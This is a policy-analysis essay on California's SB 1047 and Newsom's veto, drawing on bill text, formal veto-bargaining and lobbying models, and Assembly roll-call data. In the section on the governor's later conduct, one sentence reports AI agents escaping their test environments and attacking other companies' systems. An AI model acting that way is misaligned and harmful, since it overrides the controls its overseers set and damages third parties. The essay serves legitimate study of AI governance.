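# SB 1047 and the Governor's Veto: Legislative Majorities, Lobbying and the Will to Restrain Frontier AI

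## How SB 1047 passed and was vetoed, and three readings of the outcome

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both chambers of the legislature passed it by wide margins in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

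Several AI companies had promised the White House in 2023, and an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to test their models for dangerous abilities, but no law required them to keep those promises. Shortly after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the legislature, in passing SB 1047, had done what Congress had not managed to do. Such a law would also have the most effect in California, because so many of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

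In November 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom released recommendations that went further than SB 1047. They would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of an AI system they judged dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This makes the veto hard to interpret. It might mean that California was unwilling to restrain its most valuable industry, or that the state was willing but one official, under pressure, overruled it. Or Newsom may simply have disliked this bill.

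### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on developers of "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A covered model that was trained further also counted if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

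The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted as well.

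Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy, and build the ability to shut the model down promptly. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and they could not silence or punish employees who took concerns to the authorities.

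The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

The shutdown clause let the developer decide when to shut down a model, but required the protocol to describe when it would do so. A state official who wanted a model shut down would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

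### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. An ordinary California bill needs a majority of all the members of each chamber, which the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* puts at 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The Senate voted first and passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

The text then changed a good deal in the Assembly. On 15 August, after discussions with industry, Wiener amended it. The tracker kept by Tech Policy Press lists the main concessions:

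- Civil penalties replaced the criminal penalty for perjury that developers would have faced over false statements.
- A proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared.
- The attorney general lost much of the power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred.
- Developers now owed "reasonable care", where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance".

One change made the bill stricter by moving the first yearly audits from 2028 up to 2026, according to the successive digests collected on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page. The digests also show the ban on release narrowing from models that "can" cause critical harm to models that "will", though both versions applied only where the risk was unreasonable.

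The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August. A bill amended in the second chamber returns to the first for a "concurrence" vote, in which members accept or reject the new text, according to the California Budget Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. The Senate concurred the next day by 30 to 9. The Senate therefore voted on two rather different versions of the bill, and only its second vote was on the version that reached Newsom.

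Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, a California governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. The governor usually has 12 days to act, but has until 30 September for bills that the legislature passes just before its 1 September cutoff in an even-numbered year. Because a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, Newsom could block SB 1047 only by returning it with his objections, which he did one day before the deadline.

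In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill sorted models by training cost and computing power, and so could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

The California legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members of each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members) vote to do so. Because the rule counts all members, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The California Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2024), a list of bills that Newsom had returned, has the required number of votes above each veto message and, below it, the question of whether the bill shall become law despite the governor's objections.

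From 1 September of an even-numbered year, neither chamber may pass bills, except those on elections, taxes, routine spending or urgent matters, and those the governor has vetoed. Legislators who wanted to answer Newsom's objections with a reworked bill, passed by a simple majority, therefore had to wait for the next session. In 2024 their realistic choice was to override him or let the matter drop. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page lists "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" as the last action. The override deadline passed on 30 November without a vote in either chamber.

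### Three readings of the veto

The first explanation, the unwillingness reading, is that California as a whole would not restrain AI. Anton Leicht, who follows the politics of AI policy, comes closest to this view. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, he expected governments abroad to draw two conclusions. If even California, with its commanding lead, thought safety rules too expensive, poorer competitors could hardly afford them. And if a left-leaning government that tends to favor regulation and is close to the industry would not enact a safety bill, perhaps the case for the bill was weak.

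Leicht was mostly predicting how others would interpret the veto. His own claim was narrower, and referred to the "unwillingness" of the Californian executive. The full unwillingness reading holds only if the legislature's votes reflected less support than they seemed to, or if the public's support was shallow.

On the veto-player reading, the state was willing to restrain frontier AI, but a few lobbied officials stopped it. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Transformer's editorial *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* puts this case about as forcefully as anyone has. It argued that scientists, unions, actors, AI workers and the general public wanted the bill, and that the legislature passed it despite fierce opposition from investors and technology companies. Newsom, it argued, had presidential ambitions and was unwilling to risk crossing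 those opponents.

The merits reading is based on what Newsom wrote. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Kohler and Klaus described the veto as the decision of a governor who shared the bill's aims but wanted another approach. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, saw the veto as caution about a new technology and thought that more pragmatic safety policy might follow.

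Many people who followed the bill did not believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to mean its effect on small developers, but he now faulted it for leaving small models out. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. He offered three other explanations: worry about the effect on industry and innovation, successful lobbying, and the presidency. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, also predicted that Newsom would veto a more comprehensive bill.

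This is a strong argument against the stated reason, but a weaker one against the merits reading as a whole. Even if Newsom feared for the industry and presented that fear as a complaint about coverage, he was still objecting to this bill and might sign a lighter one. Mowshowitz himself expected Newsom to sign some other AI regulation before long.

A governor who had given in to lobbyists might also sign a lighter bill, so signing one would not show that he meant his stated objections to SB 1047. A better test would be whether he signs a bill that meets those objections but that the industry still opposes.

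The table sets out what one should expect to find under each reading.

| Evidence | Unwillingness reading | Veto-player reading | Merits reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Soft majorities: members vote yes to be seen doing so, and avoid votes that would cost them something | Firm majorities that hold up when a vote is costly | No firm expectation about totals; members who want AI rules disagree about the design of this one |
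| Lobbying | Lobbying works on legislators too, or is hardly necessary because the state needs the industry's taxes and jobs | Lobbying fails in the legislature and succeeds with the governor and those close to him | Lobbying occurs, but is a poor guide to which AI bills he signs |
| Polls | Voters oppose such rules, or favor them without caring much | Large majorities favor the bill and keep doing so after hearing the arguments against it | Voters favor regulation in general and have weaker views on how to design it |
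| The governor's later conduct | He goes on refusing binding rules, and the legislature gives up sending them | He signs what the industry will tolerate and refuses what it fights, until the political costs change | He signs a frontier-model law that meets his objections, even against the industry's wishes |

A poll in which most voters favor AI regulation doesn't help much in choosing between the veto-player reading and the merits reading, because both would predict it. Newsom's later conduct is more useful evidence, including his signing of a successor law, SB 53, in 2025. But circumstances had also changed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he took up parts of the vetoed bill again in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Someone who held the merits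 reading could take this as proof that he had meant what he wrote in 2024, while a proponent of the veto-player reading could answer that public alarm had made it politically easier to defy the industry.

The readings can each be partly true. Newsom may have had honest doubts about computing thresholds, but heard those doubts mostly from people with money at stake. It would then be useful to ask how much each cause contributed, and whether he would have signed the same bill if nobody had lobbied him.

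### Which California was unwilling?

Part of the disagreement arises because "the state" can mean the electorate, the legislature or the executive, and each played a different role in what happened to SB 1047.

The electorate never voted on the bill. Its views were represented only by polls and by what legislators and the governor believed voters would reward or punish. The legislature approved the bill three times, twice in the Senate and once in the Assembly, but it is harder to tell whether members wanted it to become law or only wanted to have voted for it. There is less doubt about the executive, because on all three readings the governor refused to accept this particular law in September 2024.

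The claim that "California refused to regulate frontier AI" is correct about the governor's office but misleading about the legislature, which passed SB 1047. The veto-player reading depends on this difference. Anyone who holds the unwillingness reading has to show that the legislature's majority was weaker than its size suggests.

Even if Newsom had signed the bill, how hard it pressed on developers would have depended on the executive branch. The bill set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the rules on which models counted as covered. The governor would have appointed five of the nine, subject to Senate confirmation, and could also have appointed the board's executive officer, who would have served at the governor's pleasure. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, would have brought the lawsuits.

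### Why the answer matters for forecasts

People who try to estimate the risk from advanced AI have to guess whether a government would step in to stop a dangerous system. There are few real cases to learn from, and SB 1047 is one of the better ones, partly because it was a California bill. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Leicht argued that interrupting an illegal training run or shutting down a dangerous model would therefore often have to happen in California. Officials elsewhere might then ask what use their own laws were if California would not help enforce them. Washington was not an obvious substitute, since KQED reported at the time of the veto that most political analysts saw the states as the only hope for aggressive regulation of technology.

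A forecaster who accepts the unwillingness reading should lower the odds of intervention in every scenario, because electing a different governor would not change much. On the veto-player reading, the odds depend heavily on who holds a few offices and whom those people listen to. This can raise the odds as well as lower them, because a legislature typically hands decisions like an emergency shutdown to the executive, and an official who can block a willing majority might also be able to act quickly without waiting for one. On the merits reading, the veto should barely change the estimate, since it was a judgment about thresholds and uses and had little to do with whether to act in an emergency.

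SB 1047 also differs from the event that forecasters care about. The bill would have required precautions in advance, for models that Kohler and Klaus placed just beyond the flagship systems of the day. Stopping a dangerous system means acting, perhaps within hours, against a product that already exists and that customers rely on. Visible danger could make officials bolder than they were in 2024, but the money at stake could make them more timid. A single veto in calm conditions is weak evidence about which effect would be stronger.

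Signing SB 1047 would not have settled the matter either, because the bill did not give the state its own power to order a shutdown. The 2026 recommendations would allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap AI systems' development of their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). To become law, they must pass the same two chambers and then go to a governor who can sign or veto them.

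## What a veto can and cannot reveal in theory

Political scientists have formal models of what happens when an executive can veto a legislature's bills. Applied to SB 1047, these models make explicit how much a single veto can reveal about a governor. But most were designed with presidents and Congress in mind, and California departs from their assumptions in ways that matter.

### Who can stop a bill

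In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compared governments by their capacity to change policy. Veto players are those who must agree to change the status quo, the law as it stands if no bill passes. A legislative chamber that decides by majority counts as one veto player. The alternatives that all the veto players would accept in place of the status quo form its "winset". If the winset is empty, no bill can pass, and if it is small, only modest bills can. The winset shrinks as veto players are added, as their preferences move apart, and as each chamber or party becomes more united, since a divided body can form a majority for change in more ways.

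An ordinary California bill faces three veto players: the Assembly, the Senate and the governor. The theory identifies where a bill can be blocked, but it does not explain why it is blocked there. Under all three readings of the SB 1047 veto, Newsom was a veto player in this sense. The veto-player reading also includes a claim about lobbying, which needs separate evidence.

Party control complicates the count of veto players. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis argued that a player whose position lies between those of the others adds no further obstacle, so an analyst can leave that player out. If parties were disciplined and one party held both chambers and the executive, the count would fall to one, and that player would be unlikely to veto its own bill. Democrats held all three in California in 2024, so applying the rule mechanically gives the wrong answer. Tsebelis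 did not apply it mechanically to Washington, because American legislators do not vote in disciplined blocs. For 1993–94, when Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress, he counted three veto players with similar but not identical positions. The same approach seems right for California, though it does not explain why the governor and the legislature, usually close, were far enough apart on this bill for a veto.

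In *Pivotal Politics*, Keith Krehbiel argued that the decisive vote on a bill in Congress is usually the one that would override a presidential veto or end a filibuster (the Senate tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate), rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Deadlock can therefore occur even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and the bills that pass tend to have large majorities.

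Only the veto part of Krehbiel's account applies to SB 1047. In his model of Congress, a bill often needs a large majority to become law. A California bill doesn't if the governor is willing to sign it, so something else must explain the large majorities for SB 1047.

### A worked example

Imagine a line from 0, meaning no rules for frontier AI, to 10, the strictest rules anyone proposes. The status quo is 0 and the legislature sends the governor a bill at 7. Everyone has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

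A governor whose ideal is 3 vetoes a bill at 7 when the status quo is 0, because the bill is four points from his ideal and the status quo is only three. Yet he wants some regulation and would sign any bill up to 6. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general rule that an executive whose ideal *p* lies above the status quo *q* accepts anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q*. When *q* is 0, the upper limit is twice his ideal, so a governor whose ideal is 0 signs nothing.

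Both governors veto the bill at 7, as would any governor whose ideal is below 3.5, the midpoint between the bill and the status quo. An observer therefore learns from the veto only that the governor's ideal is below 3.5. The governor might oppose every AI law, or might be willing to sign one nearly as strict as the bill he vetoed.

The ideal point in this model is the position that guides the governor's decision, which could reflect his own judgment about AI, fear of donors, worry about tax revenue or hopes of higher office. A governor who sincerely favored rules at 5 but let lobbyists talk him down to 3 would act the same as one who had always been at 3. The model therefore cannot separate the veto-player reading from the merits reading.

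The inference also depends on policies varying along only one line. Newsom's written objections concerned which systems the bill burdened, as well as how strict it was. Suppose a second scale measures the burden on ordinary, low-risk uses, and the bill scores 7 for strictness toward dangerous uses and 8 for this burden. Having no law scores 0 on both. A governor who wants 7 on the first scale and 0 on the second is eight points from the bill and seven from no law, so he vetoes the bill. An observer using the single line would place him below 3.5, although he wanted exactly the bill's strictness toward dangerous uses.

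#### Adding the override

Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the outcome also depends on a legislator called the override pivot. If the 80 Assembly members are ranked from the one who wants the loosest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest, the 54th vote needed for an override comes from the 27th member from the loose end. In the Senate, where an override needs 27 of 40 votes, the last vote comes from the 14th. The override pivot is whichever of these two members wants looser rules, because both chambers must reach two-thirds.

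If the pivot's ideal is 4, the pivot prefers the bill at 7 to no law, and the override succeeds. If it is 2, the pivot sides with the governor and the veto stands. Read literally, the lack of an override in 2024 would mean that the pivot's ideal was also below 3.5.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about the governor, because legislators in the model care only about the policy. A Democratic member who wanted SB 1047 might still have been reluctant to defy a Democratic governor who would later sign or veto the member's other bills. Not voting also has the same effect as voting no, so absences raise the share of voting members needed for an override. If 16 of the 80 Assembly members did not vote, an override would need 54 of the remaining 64, or 84 percent.

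#### When events move the governor

Suppose a series of AI accidents moves the governor's ideal from 3 to 5. He will then sign any bill up to 10, the top of the scale, so the bill he vetoed at 7 becomes law. A much smaller move could have the same effect, since a governor at 3.4 vetoes the bill and one at 3.6 signs it. A governor can therefore reverse his decision on a bill without changing his views much.

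A milder law passed in the meantime also changes which bills the governor will accept. Say the governor, still at 3, signs a bill at 3, as Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in 2025. The status quo is now 3. If events then move him to 5, he accepts bills only up to 7, whereas with no law in place he would have accepted bills up to 10. The teaching slides on Krehbiel's theory from MIT OpenCourseWare make the more general point that a moderate status quo is hard to move. A first law can make a second, stricter one harder to pass, because the first stays in force if the governor vetoes the second.

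### Vetoes as bargaining

Cameron and McCarty show that vetoes should never happen when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In the example, a legislature that knew the governor would sign a bill at 6, and that it could not override him, would have sent 6 instead of 7. It would have gotten most of what it wanted and avoided a veto, but the governor's power to veto would still have moved the law from 7 to 6. Cameron emphasizes this effect in an essay on the presidential veto, and it may have shaped SB 1047 too. The bill that reached Newsom could already have been a compromise between what members wanted and what they thought he would accept.

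Vetoes appear once the legislature is unsure of the governor's preferences. Suppose legislators want 7 and think the governor's ideal is either 4, in which case he signs anything up to 8, or 2, in which case he signs nothing above 4. A bill at 4 is safe but leaves them three points short of what they want. A bill at 7 gives them everything they want if he signs it but leaves them seven points short if he vetoes it. They should risk 7 if they think the chance that his ideal is 2 is below three in seven, or about 43 percent. On this account, a veto occurs when legislators take that risk and lose, so it reflects their mistaken beliefs about the governor as much as what he wanted.

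A veto can also win concessions. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* studies how presidents facing a hostile Congress used threats and vetoes to obtain bills they liked better. Even a governor who prefers the bill to no law may veto it for this reason. A governor at 4 would rather have 7 than 0, but if a veto persuades legislators that he is really at 2, they may come back with a bill at 4, his ideal. Signing leaves him three points from his ideal, and having no law leaves him four points away, so he gains by vetoing if he thinks the chance of getting the milder bill is better than one in four. Because a governor who bargains this way can veto the bill with an ideal above 3.5, the one firm inference from the worked example, that a veto places his ideal below 3.5, no longer holds.

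Cameron and McCarty report substantial support in the federal record for the bargaining model, including its prediction that Congress makes concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again. According to a reader's summary of Cameron's book (adambrown.info, *Cameron*), 80 percent of re-passed bills contained some concession. The summary also reports that presidents vetoed 20 percent of landmark bills when the other party controlled Congress, and that vetoes were rare under one-party control.

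California in 2024 had one-party control, so it lacked the wide gap between the parties that usually leads the model to predict vetoes. The model also predicts fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a session, because a governor gains nothing by bluffing when the legislature cannot send another version. SB 1047 reached Newsom after the legislature had finished for the year, which is some evidence that his refusal was sincere. But he had two more years with legislators who cared about the subject, and he could reasonably expect another bill.

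The governor's veto in 2024 and his signing of a milder bill in 2025 could reflect veto bargaining, or he may have objected to one design and accepted another. Under the model, the sequence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Bills sent in order to be vetoed

A legislature might also want the veto. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000) models a bill as an offer that the legislature makes to the executive while voters watch. The legislature knows what the executive will accept, but voters don't. If legislators gain more from making the executive look extreme than from changing the law, they send a popular bill that they know he will refuse. They do this even if both sides would have preferred some compromise to no law.

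Cameron and McCarty argue that this should happen only when voters are unsure where the executive stands and he cares more about the policy itself than the legislature does. Otherwise legislators would settle for a bill he could sign. They expect such vetoes to be more common in election years and to make the executive somewhat less popular. The published version, *The politics of blame* (2001), tests the last prediction on presidents' approval ratings and reports that the ratings fall after a veto.

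This theory, in its original form, is hard to believe as an account of SB 1047. It works best when rival parties control the two branches, and Democratic legislators had little reason to spend months embarrassing a Democratic governor. Wiener's August amendments also weakened the bill, which would be odd if he wanted to provoke a veto.

Cameron and McCarty describe a related idea that fits better. In Eric Magar's work, politicians value taking a position, whatever becomes of the bill. A member who expects a veto can vote yes, please supporters of AI safety and avoid the law's consequences, without any plot against the governor. The unwillingness reading depends on this mechanism to explain away the legislature's majorities. Cameron and McCarty fairly object that it is unclear why voters would reward a gesture they know to be empty. Organized groups that track votes might reward it more readily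 than voters do.

One possible test is whether people expected the veto. The bargaining model treats a veto as a miscalculation, which should surprise legislators, whereas in the blame game everyone can predict it. Cameron and McCarty cite a study by John Gilmour, who found that most presidential vetoes had been predicted in newspaper coverage and took this as support for the blame game. Expectations also matter for SB 1047, because a yes vote is better evidence of support if the member expected Newsom to sign the bill than if they expected a veto.

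### Whom should an interest group lobby?

Opponents of a bill need fewer people on their side if they wait for the governor. To defeat SB 1047 in the legislature, they had to keep 40 of the 80 Assembly members or 20 of the 40 senators from voting for it. Once the bill passed, they needed the governor to veto it and either 27 Assembly members or 14 senators to withhold their votes from an override.

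The order of moves also matters. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rival lobbies that buy votes one after the other, with the losing side always getting a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. In a small example, five legislators who don't care about the bill decide by majority, and its opponents will spend up to 6 units to defeat it. If supporters buy only three votes, opponents need to turn just one, so supporters have to pay each member 6, for a total of 18. If they buy four, opponents have to turn two, so 3 each is enough, for a total of 12. If they buy all five, opponents have to turn three, so 2 each is enough, for a total of 10, which makes the largest coalition the cheapest to defend. In the experiment reported in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019), participants playing the lobbies bought supermajorities much as the theory predicted.

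A large majority can therefore be a defense against a late attack, and does not necessarily mean that all its members care about the bill. The "payments" could be amendments or favors as well as money. But the last move against SB 1047 was the governor's veto. Extra votes in the legislature protect a bill from a veto only if members would vote again to override it, and the model does not include a governor who leads the legislators' own party and so makes that second vote uncomfortable.

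How much lobbying it takes to change a politician's decision depends on the politician's initial position. In *On Buying Legislatures* (1991), Snyder found that lobbyists seeking a change pay most to legislators who are slightly opposed to it, since firm supporters need no payment and firm opponents cost too much. By the same reasoning, defenders of the status quo should target someone slightly in favor of the bill. On the line from 0 to 10, a governor at 3.6 is 3.4 points from the bill and 3.6 from no law, so a little persuasion would be enough to produce a veto. A governor at 5 is two points from the bill and five from no law, and would need much more. The claim that lobbying changed the outcome is therefore most plausible if Newsom was close to undecided. Anyone who makes that claim while believing he strongly favored the bill has to show correspondingly strong pressure.

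Unlike these models, which treat lobbying as a way of changing votes, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) argues that it is usually a way of helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Lobbyists spend most of their time with these allies, which would make little sense if they were trying to change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain that legislators are short of time and staff, so the research, draft amendments, speeches and head counts that lobbyists supply let allies do more of what they already wanted to do. On this account, lobbying affects how much effort allies put in more than how anyone votes.

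They do allow for persuasion, but only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the outcome is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon in a legislature. A governor who is undecided on a contested bill comes close to it, since his signature or veto is public and settles the matter.

On this theory an interest group should go to legislators first in several situations:

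- It wants to change the text, because the governor can only accept or reject what he gets.
- It has a friend in a committee chair or party leader, who can delay or kill a bill with little effort.
- It expects the governor to sign, and so needs to stop the bill earlier.

*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) gives a further reason to expect lobbying at the earlier stages. In its vote-buying model, a legislative chamber has more incentive to create internal obstacles when there is a second chamber and an executive veto, and each obstacle gives lobbyists another place to apply pressure.

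Hall and Deardorff's theory fits a governor less well than a legislator. Passing a bill takes months of work by people who are short of time, whereas a veto takes a signature and a page of reasons, and a governor has a large staff and state agencies to advise him. Still, if lobbyists mostly visit people who already agree with them, as their theory holds, heavy lobbying of a governor could mean either that they changed his mind or that he already agreed. Records of meetings and donations cannot show which is true without some evidence of what he thought beforehand.

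### An illustration with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a piece of evidence is under each of two explanations. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. The probabilities in this table are invented, only to illustrate the reasoning.

| Evidence | Unwillingness reading | Veto-player reading | Merits reading | Ratio, merits to veto-player |
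|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor vetoes SB 1047 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| He later signs a milder bill that the industry tolerates | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| He later signs a bill that meets his objections and that the industry fights | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

Someone who gave the three readings equal probability before the veto would put them at about 38, 33 and 29 percent after it. This very small change is unsurprising, because people devised all three readings to explain the veto. If the Governor then signed a bill that met his objections, despite the industry's opposition, the probability of the merits reading would rise from 29 percent to about 72 percent.

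Even that result depends on timing. If serious AI accidents came first and made the industry easier to defy, the 0.15 under the veto-player reading might rise to 0.40, which would lower the ratio from 4 to 1.5.

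## What the roll-call votes measured

The claim that the will to restrain frontier AI was lacking depends on support for SB 1047 in the legislature having been weaker than its majorities suggest. The recorded vote totals alone can't show whether it was. California legislators can add their votes after the result is known or avoid taking a side by not voting, and Democrats almost never vote against one another's bills.

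### The official counts

Sources agree that the Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, but they differ on the August votes. Published counts for the Assembly vote include 41–9, 45–15, 48–16 and 49–15. Counts for the Senate's concurrence vote the next day include 29–9 and 30–9.

The official Assembly count is 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which names every member who voted. FastDemocracy, which reproduces the legislature's log of actions, gives the same figure and a Senate vote of 30 to 9.

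Most of the confusion comes from how the chambers vote. In the Assembly, members can still add their votes after the presiding officer closes the roll and announces a count. The count announced for SB 1047 was 41–9, according to CalMatters' transcript of the session, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported it as the result. Seven more ayes and seven more noes came in later. Other bills also gained votes this way that day, including the one just before SB 1047, on tribal housing, which went from 55–0 to 77–0. In the Senate, the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* gives an announced count of 29–9, and one more aye followed.

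*California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (Campus Technology, 2024) gives the vote as 45–15. This is probably a count taken while members were still adding votes, since both numbers lie between the announced and final ones. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, gives 49–15. An incomplete count can't explain that figure, because it has one more aye than the final count. The Journal lists no vote changes for SB 1047, though it does for other bills, which is evidence against a member having switched from aye to no.

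| Floor vote | Ayes | Noes | Not voting | Ayes as share of votes cast | Ayes as share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 | 97% | 80% |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 | 75% | 60% |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 | 77% | 75% |

The Assembly figures add up to 79 because one of the 80 seats was vacant.

### How the Assembly got to 41

The early count of 41–9 is still useful because it shows that SB 1047 had exactly the votes it needed when the roll closed. Before closing it, the presiding officer made eight calls for members to vote, rather than the usual three. A few minutes earlier, Steve Bennett, the Democrat who presented the bill on Wiener's behalf, had told his colleagues that he believed it was "a close bill". McKay, in *California AI Safety Bill Clears Assembly, Awaits Final Approval*, wrote that it had "squeaked through", which fairly described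 the early count but not the final one.

The presiding officer can close a vote as soon as a bill has enough ayes, so closing at 41 is not unusual in itself. A bill against legacy and donor preferences in university admissions also closed at 41 that afternoon, after four calls, but then gained another 21 ayes. Nine other bills from the same afternoon gained 12 to 27 ayes between the announced and final counts. SB 1047 gained only seven, so it had few supporters left to add once it had passed, and slow voting alone does not explain its count of 41.

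This also affects how much each vote is worth as evidence. The last members to vote before the roll closed were deciding whether the bill passed. The seven who voted aye afterwards knew it had passed, so they could please its supporters without being responsible for the outcome. Discounting all seven would leave 41 ayes among 80 members, a narrow majority.

### Who withheld support

In the final count, 46 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats voted for the bill, seven voted against it and nine did not vote. Of the 17 Republicans, two voted for it, nine voted against it and six did not vote. Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, which was true in that two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, supported the bill, but the votes against it were split much more evenly between the parties.

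Seven Democratic noes are a lot for Sacramento. According to the Digital Democracy project's 2024 count of votes since 2017, Democratic legislators vote "no" less than 1 percent of the time on average. A Democrat who dislikes another Democrat's bill usually doesn't vote on it, which hurts the bill as much as a "no" and offends its author less.

The other votes on 28 August fit that pattern. In a sample of about 30 bills from the day's Journal, SB 1047 had the fewest ayes (the others had 52 to 77), and no other bill drew more than one Democratic no. The sample includes AB 1840, one of the most disputed bills of the year, which would have opened a state home-loan program to undocumented immigrants. It passed 53 to 18, with all 17 Republicans and one Democrat voting against it. Six Democrats who were present that day did not vote. SB 1047 divided Democrats much more openly than AB 1840 did,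 and also divided Republicans.

Of the 15 members who did not vote on SB 1047, 13 almost certainly chose not to take a side. The other two, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on sick leave. The 13, seven Democrats and six Republicans, all have a recorded aye on both the bill just before SB 1047 and the bill just after it. One of them, Democrat Stephanie Nguyen, presided over part of the debate. Members can add a vote later, so a trip out of the room wouldn't explain a missing one.

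That makes the ayes more informative than usual. When nearly every Democrat votes for a bill, as happens with most bills in the sample, an aye may reflect only party habit. On SB 1047, 14 Democrats who were present withheld their support, half of them publicly. The other 46 voted aye even though they could have joined the 14 without standing out.

#### What the seven Democrats voted for instead

The Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. All seven supported some AI regulation, voting the same day for AB 2655, a bill aimed at deceptive AI-generated content about elections. McCarty presented a bill to criminalize some uses of AI to create sexual images. Irwin had written AB 2013, which CalMatters' page on SB 1047 describes as requiring AI developers to publish documentation of their training data.

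This pattern fits the merits reading, applied to legislators instead of the governor. Members who were willing to regulate AI may have rejected SB 1047 because they sincerely preferred to regulate particular uses, as most of those other bills did. But those bills also cost the developers of frontier models much less than SB 1047 would have, so a member who wanted to stay on good terms with those companies could have cast the same votes. The roll calls therefore show that the dissenters distinguished between AI bills, but they don't show the reason.

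The debate does little to explain the votes against the bill, because no opponent spoke. Bennett, Mathis and the Democrats Jim Wood, Rick Chavez Zbur and Al Muratsuchi argued for it, and 16 members then voted against it. Wood mentioned that "some of our colleagues here have been lobbied" to wait for Congress. Muratsuchi had worried that the bill might drive developers out of California, and raised this with one of its sponsors before deciding to support it.

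### Opposition grew as the bill got weaker

The bill met almost no recorded opposition for most of its time in the legislature. LegiScan's *Votes* lists no votes against it in the Senate's Judiciary (9–0), Governmental Organization (11–0) and Appropriations (5–0) committees. The full Senate then passed it 32–1, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 in June.

Votes against the bill then began to appear in the Assembly. The Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 on 2 July, and the Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August, the day Wiener made his main concessions to industry. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August.

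The unanimous committee votes are weaker evidence of support than they appear, since some members missed each of them. For example, only 11 of the 16 members of the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee voted for the bill. Some of the absent members may have had doubts. Still, open opposition clearly grew over the summer, even though the bill was getting weaker.

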